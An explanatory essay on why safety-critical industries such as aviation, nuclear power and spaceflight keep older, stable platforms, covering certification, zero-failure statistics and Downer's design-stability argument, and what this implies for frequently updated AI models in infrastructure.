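# Keeping critical technology on older, slower-changing platforms: precedents from avionics, nuclear systems and other industries, and what they imply for AI-dependent infrastructure

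## What it means to keep a critical system on an older platform

Airlines, railways, power companies and nuclear operators run some of their most important equipment on technology that most other industries gave up years ago. Often this is because the old system still works and nobody has paid for a new one. Other cases are deliberate retention, in which the people in charge turned down an available newer system and gave safety or security as their reason. Past cases of deliberate retention are newly relevant because operators have begun to build AI models into essential services, and the developers of those models replace them within months.

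### Terms

A platform is the hardware, operating software and tools on which a system's functions run. For example, an autopilot's function is to hold an aircraft on course, and its platform is the processor, the operating system and the programs engineers use to write and check its code. The function and the platform can change independently, so a replacement autopilot that does the same job for the pilot can still introduce new faults if its platform is different.

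A legacy system is one still in use after manufacturers have stopped making or selling its technology, or after most people have stopped learning it. Such a system can still be capable. The historian David Edgerton points out in *The Shock of the Old* (2008) that in March 2004 a B-52 bomber from the 1950s carried aloft NASA's X-43A, an experimental aircraft that reached about seven times the speed of sound.

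Certification is a regulator's formal approval of a design. It covers the design that the regulator examined, so a maker who changes the design must renew or extend the approval.

Operational technology means the computers that control physical equipment such as breakers, valves and signals. Errors in these computers can have direct physical effects, such as opening a valve, whereas office computer errors usually just waste time or money.

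A common-cause failure is one fault that disables several supposedly independent systems at once. Backups protect against breakdowns only if they fail separately. In the space shuttle Challenger, the booster rocket joints had a second rubber seal, or O-ring, behind the first. Leveson, Dulac and colleagues recount in *Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* that the first seal's failure led the second to fail, and that confidence in the backup had helped persuade managers to launch in cold weather.

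AI-dependent infrastructure is an essential service that cannot run as intended without the output of an AI model. An example is a power grid whose operators rely on a model's forecasts to balance supply and demand. A frozen model keeps the same parameters (the numbers set during training) after approval or installation. A hosted model runs on its provider's computers, and the operator reaches it over a network. The provider can change or withdraw it even if the operator objects.

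### Four practices

People who talk of sticking with an old system may mean any of four things:

- Freezing a design. Airliners have had oval windows ever since investigators traced the two Comet crashes of 1954 to fatigue cracks at the corners of square ones, according to the sociologist John Downer (2010), in *Anatomy of a Disaster*.
- Changing a design slowly. Airliner makers held on to aluminium long after composite materials offered obvious advantages, in Downer's account.
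- Keeping the old system beside the new one. Ships with powered steering carried hand-powered gear in case the main gear failed.
- Returning to older technology after trying the new. Some election authorities bought paperless voting machines and then went back to paper ballots.

The old technology has to meet different requirements in each practice. A frozen or slowly changing design has to do the main job, so its record matters a great deal. A reserve can be slower and cruder than the main system as long as it works when the main system does not. Edgerton calls such reserves "reserve technologies" and observes that they are usually older and simpler. He adds that rich countries keep fewer of them than they once did because the main systems have become more reliable. Returning to abandoned equipment depends on whether anyone can still make, repair and operate it.

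### A test for deliberate retention

An older system has been deliberately retained, rather than merely left in place, if an alternative was available, the people responsible rejected it, and someone with authority gave a safety or security reason at the time. Reasons given later are less reliable, because managers who could not afford a replacement have an incentive to claim that the old system was safer.

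The aluminium airliner nearly passes the full test. Manufacturers were slow to adopt composites even though they were available. Downer argues that this was because giving up aluminium meant giving up decades of knowledge about how sheet metal fatigues and behaves under stress, which design, regulation and repair all relied on. That is a safety reason, but it is largely Downer's reconstruction. The closest statement he offers from the period is 1980 testimony to Congress by the head of the US aviation regulator, who said that understanding aircraft takes fifty, sixty or seventy years, but was speaking of aircraft in general.

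Many better-known cases, including the floppy disks in the command system for American nuclear missiles, pass the test only in part. One reason is that an organisation has already paid for its old equipment and need only cover the running costs, while a replacement comes at full price. The economist Douglas Puffert notes in *Path Dependence* that inferior equipment can stay in use for this reason until it wears out. The old system can therefore stay in place year after year without anyone deciding to keep it, and then there is no record of a decision to check for a safety reason.

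Keeping an older platform can improve safety even when it is kept partly for other reasons. Leveson and colleagues credit technical stability with better accident rates in air traffic control, although they attribute that stability to an inability to introduce new technology successfully and safely. Cases like this are decent evidence of how an old platform affects safety, but they give little reason to think that anyone weighed old against new and judged well.

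### Complexity and coupling

Scholars of technology disagree about why old systems last, and their explanations imply different times to replace them. The sociologist Charles Perrow developed Normal Accident Theory in response to the 1979 partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. The theory explains accidents by two properties of the system in which they occur.

The first property is interactive complexity. In a linear system, such as an assembly line, steps follow one another and staff can see and understand the effects of a breakdown. In a complex system, such as a chemical plant that uses waste heat from one stage to warm another, parts can affect one another in ways that designers did not foresee. The second property is coupling, which describes how little slack a process has. A tightly coupled process cannot be delayed, allows only one sequence of steps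 and has few substitutes, so a failure spreads before anyone can step in. A university is complex but loosely coupled, since another teacher can take an absent teacher's class, while a dam is linear but tightly coupled. Nuclear plants are both complex and tightly coupled, so small failures there can combine into a large one.

Perrow's *Accidents, Normal* attributes the Three Mile Island accident to four failures. Three of them had happened before, and the fourth was the failure of a newly installed safety device. Staff could easily have handled any one of them alone, but together they produced misleading readings, and the operators made matters worse by following their training.

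Under Perrow's theory, an operator should replace an old system when the new one has fewer hidden interactions or leaves more time to react, and keep it when the new one adds connections, regardless of the old system's age. Newer machines are sometimes simpler. Perrow gives the example of the jet engine, which is less complex than the piston engine. He recommended abandoning, sharply cutting back or completely redesigning the most dangerous systems.

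Normal accident theory also casts doubt on keeping an old system as a backup. Two systems and a way to switch between them are more complicated than either system alone. Perrow argues in *Normal Accidents* that extra safeguards may help create new categories of accident. At Chernobyl, tests of a new safety system helped cause the meltdown.

Leveson and colleagues accept that complexity and coupling raise risk but reject Perrow's use of the idea to rate whole industries. He put nuclear weapons and aircraft in the most dangerous corner of his chart, yet in more than sixty years no nuclear weapon had detonated by accident, and airliners crash very rarely. He placed mining low on the chart, though it has always been dangerous. Perrow conceded that he might have inferred the coupling of some systems from their accident records, which would make the argument circular. Leveson and colleagues propose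 rating particular designs by their engineering instead. That makes the theory more useful for decisions about replacement, which involve choosing between two designs within the same industry.

Downer thinks a technology can be risky simply because it is new, since engineers have less experience with which to correct their mistaken beliefs about it. His example is a fuselage panel made from a new composite, which should cause little worry on Perrow's two measures because it is neither complex nor tightly coupled. He proposes a further class of accident, the "epistemic accident", which happens when a reasonable engineering belief turns out to be false, and which is more likely the further a design departs from experience. Perrow, by contrast, had counted exotic new materials among the things that make modern aircraft safer. This is probably the most important disagreement in the literature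 for anyone deciding whether to replace an old system, because a new design can be simpler than the old one and still less well understood.

### Path dependence

Economists have a less flattering explanation, path dependence, in which the outcome depends on the order of earlier choices, some of them accidental, as well as on present costs and needs. *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY*, by the economic historian Paul David (1985), illustrates this with the typewriter keyboard. The QWERTY layout was nearly complete by 1873, after changes meant to stop the typebars from jamming. At the start of the 1880s the United States had perhaps 5,000 machines with that keyboard. Then touch typing arrived, and the first people to teach it used QWERTY. Offices bought QWERTY machines because typists knew the layout, which gave more typists a reason to learn it. By the mid-1890s the industry was settling on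 QWERTY, just as better mechanisms were removing the original reason for it.

David named three conditions for such "lock-in". The parts of the system must fit one another, as a keyboard must fit a typist's training. Each additional user must make the standard cheaper or more useful for the others. And people must have invested in equipment or skills they cannot easily convert.

The economist W. Brian Arthur illustrated the mechanism with a numerical example, which Puffert reproduces. Suppose technique A is worth 10 to its first adopter and gains 1 for every ten people who have already chosen it. Technique B is worth 4 to its first adopter but gains 3 for every ten. The first person picks A, and so does everyone after, because B still has no users and is still worth only 4. After ninety adoptions A is worth 19, but B would have been worth 31 with the same number of adopters.

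Infrastructure easily meets David's conditions. The railway engineer George Stephenson took his track gauge, 4 feet 8½ inches, from the coal tramways he knew, and trains now run on it at 300 kilometres an hour. None of the early equipment is still in use, but the gauge has lasted because railways almost never replace all their track and rolling stock at once, and each new part has to fit the old ones.

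On this view, an old system will stay in use after engineers starting afresh would no longer choose it, and its survival is no evidence that it is safe or even good. Economists disagree about whether that is a problem. Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis argue that where people can foresee the gains from a better technique and can coordinate, somebody will profit by organising the switch. If nobody does, the switch probably costs more than it is worth, and keeping the old technique is efficient. They also cite studies in which QWERTY's main rival had an advantage of no more than two to six per cent. Defenders of path dependence, Puffert among them, reply that people who adopt a new technique seldom know how much they will benefit from it later. Both sides can agree that a system should be replaced when the gains exceed the full cost of switching, including the cost of getting everyone to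 move together. A single user who moves first may bear that cost and gain little.

Downer's work makes it harder to separate inertia from safety as reasons for keeping an older platform. If engineers have based a design on lessons from past failures, and those lessons become less relevant as the design changes, then one drawback of switching is a loss of safety.

### Old technology in use

Edgerton objects to the usual question of why an old technology "persists" because it implies that the new one is better and that slow adoption needs an excuse. He prefers to look at what people use. Steam power was more important in 1900 than in 1800, and the use of a technology typically peaks decades after its invention. No society could adopt every new technology, so choosing one always means resisting others.

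In economic history, a technology's importance can be measured by how much better it is than the best alternative. Robert Fogel compared American railways with canals and horse-drawn wagons and estimated that the railways had raised national output in 1890 by less than 5 per cent, or a year or two of growth. By the same standard, an operator should replace an old system when the new one does that particular job even slightly better, regardless of the age of either. The standard is harder to apply to safety, because the benefit may be a disaster that does not happen, which ordinary accounts do not record.

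In his history of aircraft materials, Edgerton argues that designers between the world wars moved from wood to metal largely because they believed metal was the material of the future. Successful wooden aircraft, such as the British Mosquito, still flew in the Second World War. If he is right, metal airframes began as a fashionable choice and became the cautious one through decades of use and lessons from accidents. The composites that manufacturers later approached warily resemble, in principle, the plywood and glue of the interwar years.

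### Claimed benefits and costs

Defenders of older platforms claim some or all of these benefits for them:

- Evidence. A design builds up service experience, the record of its failures and failure-free hours in real use. The record belongs to particular operating conditions, meaning the inputs, environments and uses in which the design earned it.
- Diversity. Different technologies performing the same function are less likely to share an error. A nuclear reactor may have a hardwired backup, which consists of fixed circuits or relays and contains no software.
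- Isolation. Attackers cannot reach a system over a network to which it has no connection. Engineers call complete physical separation an air gap.
- A working fallback. Staff can carry on, perhaps at a slower pace, when the newer system fails.
- Ease of inspection. A person can follow a circuit of relays or recount a pile of ballots, whereas a large program is much harder to check.

Keeping an older platform also has disadvantages. One is obsolescence, the loss of the parts, suppliers, tools or skilled people that a working system needs, which tends to get worse with time. The operator also forgoes improvements in capacity and efficiency, and sometimes in safety. Known weaknesses may remain because fixing them would mean changing a certified design. Postponing replacement can also make it harder, as the people who understood the old system retire.

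## How an unchanged design builds up evidence of safety

The main safety argument for keeping an old design is that long use has shown how often it fails. The strength of that argument depends on how rare failures have to be. US aviation regulators set one of the strictest targets, requiring each system whose failure could bring down an airliner to fail less than once in a billion flight hours. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) explains why this figure is reasonable. In a fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying for 30 years, a system that just met the target would still have about a one in ten chance of failing catastrophically at least once, and each aircraft has many such systems.

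### Why testing cannot show it

A billion hours is about 114,000 years, so a single unit that just met the target would run for that long, on average, before it failed. Testing more units at once shortens the wait, but not enough. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, a 1993 paper by NASA researchers Butler and Finelli, gives the times for a target ten times stricter, a one-in-a-billion chance of failure during a ten-hour flight. One unit would need 1.14 million years, ten units about 114,000 years and 10,000 units 114 years. Even then, the testers would have seen only one failure, too few for a good estimate.

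Finding and fixing faults during testing does not help much either. Butler and Finelli used results from an earlier experiment in which programmers corrected a program one fault at a time. Between the first correction and the sixth, the chance of failure on each input fell from 98 per cent to less than 0.1 per cent. If the improvement continued at the same rate, the program would reach the target after 23 corrections, but finding the last of those faults would take about 340,000 years. Testers find the faults that cause frequent failures first, and the remaining ones are harder and harder to find. Littlewood and Strigini cite data from large software systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in every 5,000 years of running.

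Faster computers have since allowed much longer simulated tests. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, a review of their own earlier paper, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) welcomed this but said that the doubt then moves to the test equipment and to whatever decides if each answer was correct. They still thought that some requirements were impossible to demonstrate before a system entered service. They also denied ever having proposed a fixed numerical limit on what can be demonstrated, since that depends on the system and the available evidence.

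Manufacturers get round the problem by testing the parts and calculating the reliability of the whole. Downer (2009), in *When Failure is an Option*, gives the basic sum. If a component has a 1 in 10,000 chance of failing over some period, two of them have a 1 in 100 million chance of both failing, provided that their failures are independent. In June 1982 volcanic ash stopped all four engines of a British Airways 747 over the Indian Ocean. The industry had thought this so unlikely that it taught pilots to treat any sign of it as an instrument fault. (The crew got the engines going again and landed safely.)

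Butler and Finelli calculated how much the estimated reliability of redundant software depends on assuming that the programs' errors are independent. Suppose three programs vote once a second, and each gives a wrong answer once in a million times. If their errors are independent, the system will fail about once in 93 million hours, but if they are not, the chance of failure in any hour could be as high as about 1 per cent.

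### What failure-free service can show

Aircraft in service build up far more hours than any test. To turn those hours into a claim about safety, assume that a design fails at a constant rate of λ per hour. The chance that it gets through T hours without failing is then e^(−λT). Now suppose that it has in fact had no failures. A high value of λ would have made that very unlikely, and statisticians commonly reject any value that gives the observed result less than a 5 per cent chance. The highest value that survives is the one for which

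e^(−λT) = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives λT = 2.996, so λ is about 3/T. After T hours without a failure, an operator can therefore claim with 95 per cent confidence that the failure rate is below 3/T, the zero-failure bound.

To support a claim of one failure in a billion hours, T has to be three billion hours. A fleet of 5,000 aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year, accumulates 15 million hours a year, so it would need 200 years without a single failure of the system to support the claim.

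| Record with no failures | Hours | Failure rate is below (95% confidence) |
|---|---|---|
| One unit running for a year | 8,760 | 1 in 2,920 hours |
| 5,000 aircraft for 1 year | 15 million | 1 in 5 million hours |
| 5,000 aircraft for 20 years | 300 million | 1 in 100 million hours |
| 5,000 aircraft for 200 years | 3 billion | 1 in 1 billion hours |

Littlewood and Strigini reach much the same conclusion by a different method, which updates an observer's initial beliefs as evidence arrives. If an observer with no prior opinion sees a system run for some period without failing, they should give even odds that it will run that long again without failing. Someone who believes after 1,000 hours of testing that a system will probably last a million hours must have believed it before the testing began.

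A clean record is good evidence that failures are rare in the conditions the system has already met, but weaker evidence about anything else. American telephone exchanges in the Bell system reportedly met a target of no more than three minutes out of service per year, until a large outage on 15 January 1990. Identical copies of a program also share every fault, so running a thousand of them on the same routine inputs adds many hours to the record but little evidence about how the program handles unusual inputs.

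The bound also assumes that the failure rate stays the same as equipment ages. That is reasonable for software, which does not wear out, but not for metal. In April 1988 an Aloha Airlines 737 lost an eighteen-foot strip of its fuselage in flight, and a flight attendant died. As Downer recounts, salt water had seeped between the metal sheets of the skin and corroded them, and fatigue cracks then spread from the rivets. Engineers knew that some early 737s had skin prone to cracking. They expected the cracks to grow slowly enough for inspectors to find them, and they had designed the skin so that any rupture would stay small. Years of safe flights by younger aircraft could not have shown whether either assumption held for a corroded aircraft.

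### What a design change does to the record

The failure rate in the formula applies to one design in one set of operating conditions. When engineers change part of the design, the new part starts with no hours, but the earlier hours still count for the rest of the design as long as the new part does not affect how the rest behaves.

A bad fix can make a program less reliable, and Littlewood and Strigini point out that there is no limit to how much. They say the only way to be confident in a fix is to run the program for a long time afterwards. They also cite evidence that in some large systems with a long history of fixes, the next fix was as likely to make things worse as better. Similarly, strengthening one part of a mechanical structure can shift load to another part that wasn't designed to carry it.

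Frequent updates therefore limit how much evidence each version can build up. If the manufacturer in the example above replaced a program every year, no version would run for more than 15 million hours, and the bound would never fall below one failure in 5 million hours. With monthly updates, the limit would be about one in 420,000. To claim a lower failure rate, the manufacturer would have to show that hours from earlier versions still count as evidence for the current one.

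Engineers call one version of that case a "proven in use" argument. *Basic requirements for proven-in-use arguments* (Schäbe and Braband, 2015) says it is needed when a product with a service history is moved into a setting it was not developed for, such as when an off-the-shelf component goes into a safety system. *Safety design concepts for statistical machine learning components* (2020) explains that the argument requires exactly the same software and processor that built up the service history, and that IEC 61508, a general standard for safety-related electronics, calls for a long history of use, such as a year or more. The paper adds that these conditions can keep makers of machine-learning components from improving them quickly by retraining.

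The equivalent list for a language-model service is longer. *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* (2026) lists the model's weights, the system prompt, the retrieval system, the filters and the routing of requests, any of which can undermine part of an earlier assessment if it changes.

Discarding the whole record after every change would waste information, and statisticians have looked for ways to keep some of it. But it is hard to know how similar the old and new designs are. Littlewood and Strigini ask how similar building an automatic landing system is to building an electronic flight control system, and conclude that nobody has a convincing way to measure this. *Expert Elicitation for Reliable System Design* (2007) recommends asking experts to estimate the effect of the change, but warns that their uncertainty will often outweigh everything learned from the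 old system.

*Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026) gives a numerical example in which a self-driving vehicle moves to a new operating area. The assessors begin 80 per cent confident in the vehicle. They are also 90 per cent confident in an assumption that links its safety in the two areas, partly because difficult situations are rarer in the new one. After 200 clean trials in the new area and none in the old, their confidence in the vehicle is 84.4 per cent. Adding 1,000 clean trials from the old area raises it to 89.9 per cent, where it levels off. Old experience helps, but the assumptions that connect it to the new situation limit how much. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes related results, in which experience from before a change is useful when data from after it are scarce.

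Another approach is to estimate the probability that a program has no faults at all. *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (2014) proposes testing a theory of certification built on this idea. If assessors are justifiably 90 per cent sure that a program has no faults, there is at least a 90 per cent chance that it will never fail, however long it runs. Failure-free service can then raise that probability. This avoids the need for billions of hours of operation, but the assessors still have to justify their initial 90 per cent, and do so again for each new version.

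### Downer's explanation of airliner safety

Regulators predict before a new airliner model carries passengers that its critical systems will meet the one-in-a-billion target. The statistics suggest this should be impossible, but *The Aviation Paradox* (Downer, 2017) argues that service has generally proved the regulators right. Service can more plausibly confirm the safety of a whole aircraft than of each of its systems. If an airliner had a hundred critical systems that each just met the target, they would together fail about once in 10 million hours. Two failure-free years in the example fleet could confirm that combined rate, but they would not show that any one system met its own target.

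Downer's explanation is that regulators do not really rely on tests and calculations, whatever their paperwork suggests. In practice they look at how earlier airliners have performed and check that the changes will not make the new one worse. His argument has four steps:

1. Manufacturers change little from one model to the next, so the record of the old models is relevant to the new one. This is what he calls design stability.
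2. Large fleets flying for many years run into rare faults that tests missed.
3. Investigators find out what went wrong, and engineers correct the design and the tests.
4. The next model is similar enough for those corrections to apply to it as well, so the improvements add up.

A regulator can predict how reliable a new airliner will be from good data on a similar predecessor's failures, without the investigations. The investigations are what make airliners safer over time.

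A fault that appears once in 5,000 years of running would almost certainly never appear on a single aircraft. In a fleet of 5,000, each flying 3,000 hours a year, it would appear about once every three years. If the manufacturer replaced the program every year, most faults of this kind would disappear before anyone saw them, and the replacements would bring new ones.

As evidence for the first step, Downer points to innovations that manufacturers delayed. Fly-by-wire controls, which send the pilot's commands electronically, were expected to save weight and fuel, but manufacturers waited to adopt them until military aircraft had used them for decades.

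### Concorde and nuclear reactors

Concorde is Downer's example of an airliner that broke with the tradition. It cruised at 1,354 miles per hour, more than twice as fast as any airliner flying today, and needed a new wing shape, heat-resistant alloys and a nose that moved so the pilots could see the runway. Only 14 entered service, and they flew from 1976 to 2003 with one serious accident, the crash of Air France Flight 4590 near Paris in July 2000.

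Concorde crashed once in 27 years, but Downer counts only about 50,000 Concorde flights, against about 232 million by the Boeing 737 over the same period. He concludes that Concorde was at least ten times less reliable than ordinary airliners. He gives no source for either count, but the comparison does not need the 737 count, because he also cites an estimate that someone who took a random airline flight every day would need 19,000 years to reach an even chance of dying in a crash. That works out at about one chance in 10 million per flight.

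Concorde's rate was one crash in 50,000 flights. Because this rests on a single crash, the true rate could plausibly have been anywhere between one in 9,000 and one in 2 million. Even the best of these rates is five times worse than the estimate for ordinary flights, so Downer's conclusion would hold even if his count were fairly far off. Concorde had no fatal crashes before July 2000, but by the zero-failure bound, that record could rule out only a crash rate worse than about one in 17,000 flights.

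It is harder to show that the design's novelty caused the crash. Downer notes that Concorde's engines shared housings, which regulations forbid in other airliners, and that this arrangement contributed to the accident. The link is plausible, but it rests on one accident involving one unusual aircraft.

Downer argues that the airliners' method cannot work for nuclear reactors because there are too few of them and they differ too much from one another. The world had about 400 working reactors in 2011. If all of them had run for 60 years without an accident, the zero-failure bound would be one accident in 8,000 reactor-years. Downer says even that record would fall short of what regulators require by a factor of about ten. The actual record is worse. Published estimates range from one serious meltdown in 1,300 reactor-years to one in 3,600.

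Reactors also work on several different principles, each type has gone through several generations, and builders adapt individual plants to local earthquake and flood risks. After the accidents at Chernobyl and Fukushima, nuclear experts stressed that those designs had little in common with plants elsewhere. Downer replies that if an accident at one plant isn't evidence about the safety of another, then years without accidents aren't either. He accepts that some lessons apply across plants, such as not putting all the backup generators underground. Parts used in many plants can also build up their own records, but those records provide little evidence of how the parts behave together.

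An unchanged design therefore produces strong statistical evidence only when many copies are in heavy use. A utility that freezes the design of a dozen control rooms will learn something from each failure, but it will not build up a record like that of the airliners in its lifetime.

### Objections to Downer's argument

Boeing's 787, whose structure is largely composite, is a difficult case for the claim that airliners change only slightly. A 2016 study by Slayton and Spinardi found that many aviation engineers regarded the aircraft's move to composites as a radical innovation. Downer acknowledges the study but answers that outsiders need not adopt the engineers' definition of radical, and that the engineers' reaction shows how cautious the industry is.

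Downer's answer is not entirely convincing. If a large change counts as small whenever the aircraft turns out to be safe, no airliner could ever count against the theory. Downer needs a measure of similarity that does not depend on the outcome, and Littlewood and Strigini could not find one for software. He also argues that military aircraft had already used composites for decades, but he himself observes that military aircraft are far less reliable than civil ones. Decades of military flying can reveal many of a material's weaknesses without demonstrating the level of reliability that airliners need.

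Pilot training, air traffic control and incident reporting could also explain why so few airliners crash. Better traffic control does little to challenge Downer's theory, which concerns failures of the aircraft itself, and he agrees that such failures cause few of the remaining crashes. Training is a stronger alternative explanation, because skilled crews save aircraft that have failed. The pilots of the Aloha 737 and of the 747 in the ash cloud both landed, so judging those aircraft by their crashes would attribute the pilots' skill to the design. Incident reporting fits within the theory, since investigators learn from close calls as well as from crashes. The industry has pursued all of these alongside design stability, so its safety record cannot show how much each contributed. Leveson and colleagues attribute better accident rates in air traffic control to stable technology, which gives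 Downer's theory some support from outside aircraft design.

Downer's later work puts more weight on the people who run the manufacturers. *Rational Accidents* (Downer, 2024) still holds that the methods behind airliner safety transfer poorly to other technologies. In January 2024 a panel called a door plug broke away from a Boeing 737 MAX 9 in flight, apparently because somebody had left out the bolts. Downer's *What Boeing’s Door-Plug Debacle Says About the Future of Aviation Safety* distinguishes this from the failures that have taught the industry most, because ordinary quality checks should have caught it. A design's service record is good evidence that new aircraft are safe only if the factory keeps building them properly.

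The essay also describes a weakness in relying on regulators to keep designs stable. Regulators can demand more scrutiny for a new design than for a light modification of an old one, but they cannot define a light modification precisely. Much therefore depends on whether managers will give up a profitable innovation for a benefit they cannot measure. Downer traces the earlier 737 MAX crashes to avoidable design shortcomings, even though the MAX was a new version of one of the world's most heavily used airliners.

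## How certification slows change in avionics and spaceflight computers

Regulators cannot wait for billions of flight hours before they approve a new program, so they judge avionics software largely by how its developers wrote and checked it. The usual standard is DO-178C, which the American standards body RTCA published in 2011 and which both US and European regulators accept. Approval means the developers have proved that they followed a demanding process. The committee that wrote the standard ruled out inferring a failure rate from approval. When developers change the program, they have to prove again that they followed the process for everything the change might affect.

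### One small change, from request to approval

In October 2008 an Airbus A330 flying as Qantas 72 pitched down violently over the Indian Ocean, injuring more than 100 passengers. According to *Single Event Upset*, from the Belgian solar research centre SIDC, a faulty unit had sent false readings of the wing's angle to the oncoming air. Two false spikes about 1.2 seconds apart led the flight control computers to react as if the aircraft were stalling. Airbus then redesigned how its software handled such readings.

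Suppose a manufacturer wants to make a far smaller change of the same kind. Its program ignores a suspicious reading for 1.2 seconds, and the engineers want to increase that to 1.5 seconds, which means editing one number.

The manufacturer first identifies the worst effect an error in this software could have. An error here could destroy the aircraft, so the failure category is catastrophic and the software belongs to Level A, the strictest of five. The level determines how many objectives the developer must meet and how many of them must be checked by someone who didn't do the work.

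| Worst effect of an error | Software level | Objectives | Needing an independent check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | A | 71 | 30 |
| Hazardous | B | 69 | 18 |
| Major | C | 62 | 5 |
| Minor | D | 26 | 2 |
| No safety effect | E | 0 | 0 |

Typical objectives are that every requirement has a test and that all code in the program traces to a requirement. Only two objectives are unique to Level A. One concerns machine code added by the compiler, the tool that translates the engineers' text into instructions for the processor. If developers cannot trace the added code back to the original text, they must check it separately.

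Modified condition/decision coverage is a test standard that requires tests to show that every condition in each of a program's decisions can change the outcome by itself. For example, a rule might lower the nose if the angle is too steep and the speed is low, or if the pilot pushes the stick forward. These three yes-or-no conditions have eight combinations, but four well-chosen tests can show that each condition matters. A decision with ten conditions needs at least 11 tests, compared with 1,024 for every combination. This makes the standard achievable, but meeting it across a whole flight-control program still takes a great deal of work.

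Next, engineers do a change-impact analysis. They look for other code that uses the number and check whether the change affects timing, memory or the instructions to pilots. In this example, the stall protection may now react 0.3 seconds later to a real stall, and a separate monitor may take longer to declare a sensor broken after repeated bad readings. They report both effects back to the safety engineers, who may decide that 1.5 seconds is too long.

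If the change goes ahead, the developers update the requirements and rerun the tests for everything the analysis identified, including tests on the actual flight computer. They also have to justify not repeating the other tests. Finally, they submit a summary of the evidence, with an exact list of the files and tools used to produce the new version. The regulator's specialists can review the work at several stages, although regulators delegate much of this review to authorised engineers at the manufacturer. The new version can fly once the regulator, or someone acting under its authority, approves the change to the aircraft's design.

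The cost of approving a change depends little on how many lines were edited. A thousand new lines in a Level D program can be cheaper to approve than one new number in a Level A program. Switching to a newer compiler leaves the source code unchanged, but it can change the machine code throughout the program, and the developer may then have to retest all of it. Manufacturers limit this work by partitioning, which prevents programs on the same computer from using one another's memory or processing time. The evidence for one program then remains valid when another changes.

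### Why old processors are easier to approve

A new processor raises the same problem as a new compiler, but on a larger scale. The program has to run correctly and on time on the new chip, but most of the earlier timing evidence came from the old one.

Older chips have several advantages for flight computers. Users find design errors in chips for years after release. In 1994, for example, more than a year after Intel began selling the Pentium, a mathematician found that it got some divisions wrong. Manufacturers publish lists of these errors, so the developer of a flight computer can avoid the known ones in an old chip. Older chips also tend to have more predictable timing. Modern processors are fast on average because they predict which instructions will come next and keep recently used data in fast memory on the chip. When a prediction is wrong, or the data are not in that memory, the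 same code takes longer. A flight-control program must finish its calculations every few hundredths of a second, so a fast average is little use without a reliable upper limit on running time. The developer also already has compilers and test equipment for the old chip, and people who know the quirks of those tools.

Multi-core processors, which put several processing units on one chip, show how hard a newer design can be to approve. They were common in personal computers by the late 2000s, but the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) did not publish its general guidance on them, AMC 20-193, until 2022. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) followed with the matching AC 20-193 in 2024.

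The main difficulty is interference. Two programs on separate cores can slow each other down even if they exchange no data, because they share memory and internal connections. A program that takes six milliseconds when it runs alone might miss a ten-millisecond deadline when the other core is busy. Under the guidance, developers have to find how this can happen, limit the effects and verify the worst-case times. If the computer has strong enough partitioning, they can test each program separately. Otherwise they have to test all the programs running together, and changing one may require repeating the others' timing tests.

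The guidance applies to chips with two or more active cores, so a manufacturer can avoid much of the extra certification evidence by buying a modern chip and switching off all but one core, though this gives up most of the extra speed.

### Radiation and spacecraft processors

Radiation also makes spacecraft designers cautious. High-energy particles can flip a bit in a chip's memory from 0 to 1 or back, which engineers call a single-event upset, and some can damage the chip permanently. Smaller circuits store each bit with less electric charge, so it takes less energy to flip one, although each bit is also a smaller target. Radiation-hardened processors resist these effects through special materials, extra circuitry and larger components. The market for them is small and each one needs long testing, so they lag well behind ordinary chips.

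NASA's Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021, uses the RAD750 as its main processor. The RAD750 is a radiation-hardened version of the PowerPC 750, the chip family in Apple's 1998 iMac, and runs at up to 200 megahertz, slower than the iMac did. The rover's small companion helicopter, Ingenuity, used an ordinary phone processor for navigation and flew 72 times. NASA could risk using a phone processor because Ingenuity was a technology demonstration and the rover's mission did not depend on it.

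Airliners are also exposed to these particles at cruising altitude, but they do not carry hardened chips. Daniels (2026), who helped write DO-178C, explains in *Are software upsets really a cosmic mystery?* that such chips are bigger, heavier and slower, and use more power. Daniels says airliners rely mainly on redundancy. When three channels run the same calculation, the two correct results outvote one corrupted by a flipped bit. Many airliners also have memory that corrects its own errors, but this does not protect data inside the processor.

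Software can add another layer of protection. Daniels worked on the landing gear system of the Airbus A380, for which EASA required this layer even though the system was already redundant. The developers stored three copies of all critical data, one with every bit reversed, so that the program could detect and restore a corrupted copy. This method depends on the developers correctly identifying which data are critical, and they have to reconsider that whenever they add a function.

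### The Space Shuttle's computers

NASA's Space Shuttle is the best-known example of excellent software on obsolete hardware. It had its own approval process rather than DO-178C, but the economics were the same. Each orbiter carried five IBM AP-101 computers. Four ran identical programs and compared results, and the fifth held a simpler backup program written by a different contractor, in case an error in the main software made all four fail. Each of the original computers had about 424 kilobytes of memory, made of magnetic rings. That was too little to hold the software for the whole mission, so the astronauts loaded new programs from tape between phases.

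The space shuttle's first launch attempt, on 10 April 1981, failed because the backup computer could not synchronise with the main computers, delaying the flight by two days. In *The "Bug" Heard 'Round the World*, John Garman (1981), a NASA software manager, traced the fault to two small software edits. The first, made about two years before the launch attempt, introduced a tiny timing error. The second, about a year later, adjusted a delay and gave that error a one in 67 chance of appearing whenever the computers started up. Neither edit looked dangerous, and the tests missed their combined effect.

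Charles Fishman (1996), in *They Write the Right Stuff*, reported that the space shuttle's main program had 420,000 lines and that its last three versions had one error each. The last 11 versions had 17 errors in total. Fishman estimated that commercial programs of similar complexity would have had about 5,000. The work took 260 people and about $35 million a year. One planned change, to let the shuttle navigate by satellite, affected 6,366 lines, or 1.5 per cent of the program, and its specification ran to 2,500 pages.

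The error counts include only the errors people found, and the software flew only a few times a year, so the counts cannot establish the kind of failure rate airliners need. They support the claim that careful checking removes errors more strongly than the claim that no errors remained.

The physicist Richard Feynman had examined this system as a member of the commission on the 1986 Challenger accident. In *Personal Observations on the Reliability of the Shuttle*, an appendix to the commission's report, he was scathing about how managers judged the boosters and main engines, but the software impressed him. Developers checked each new line, then each module, then the whole program, after which a separate group tested it as a suspicious customer would. He counted only about six errors found at that late stage, and the teams investigated the origin of each one.

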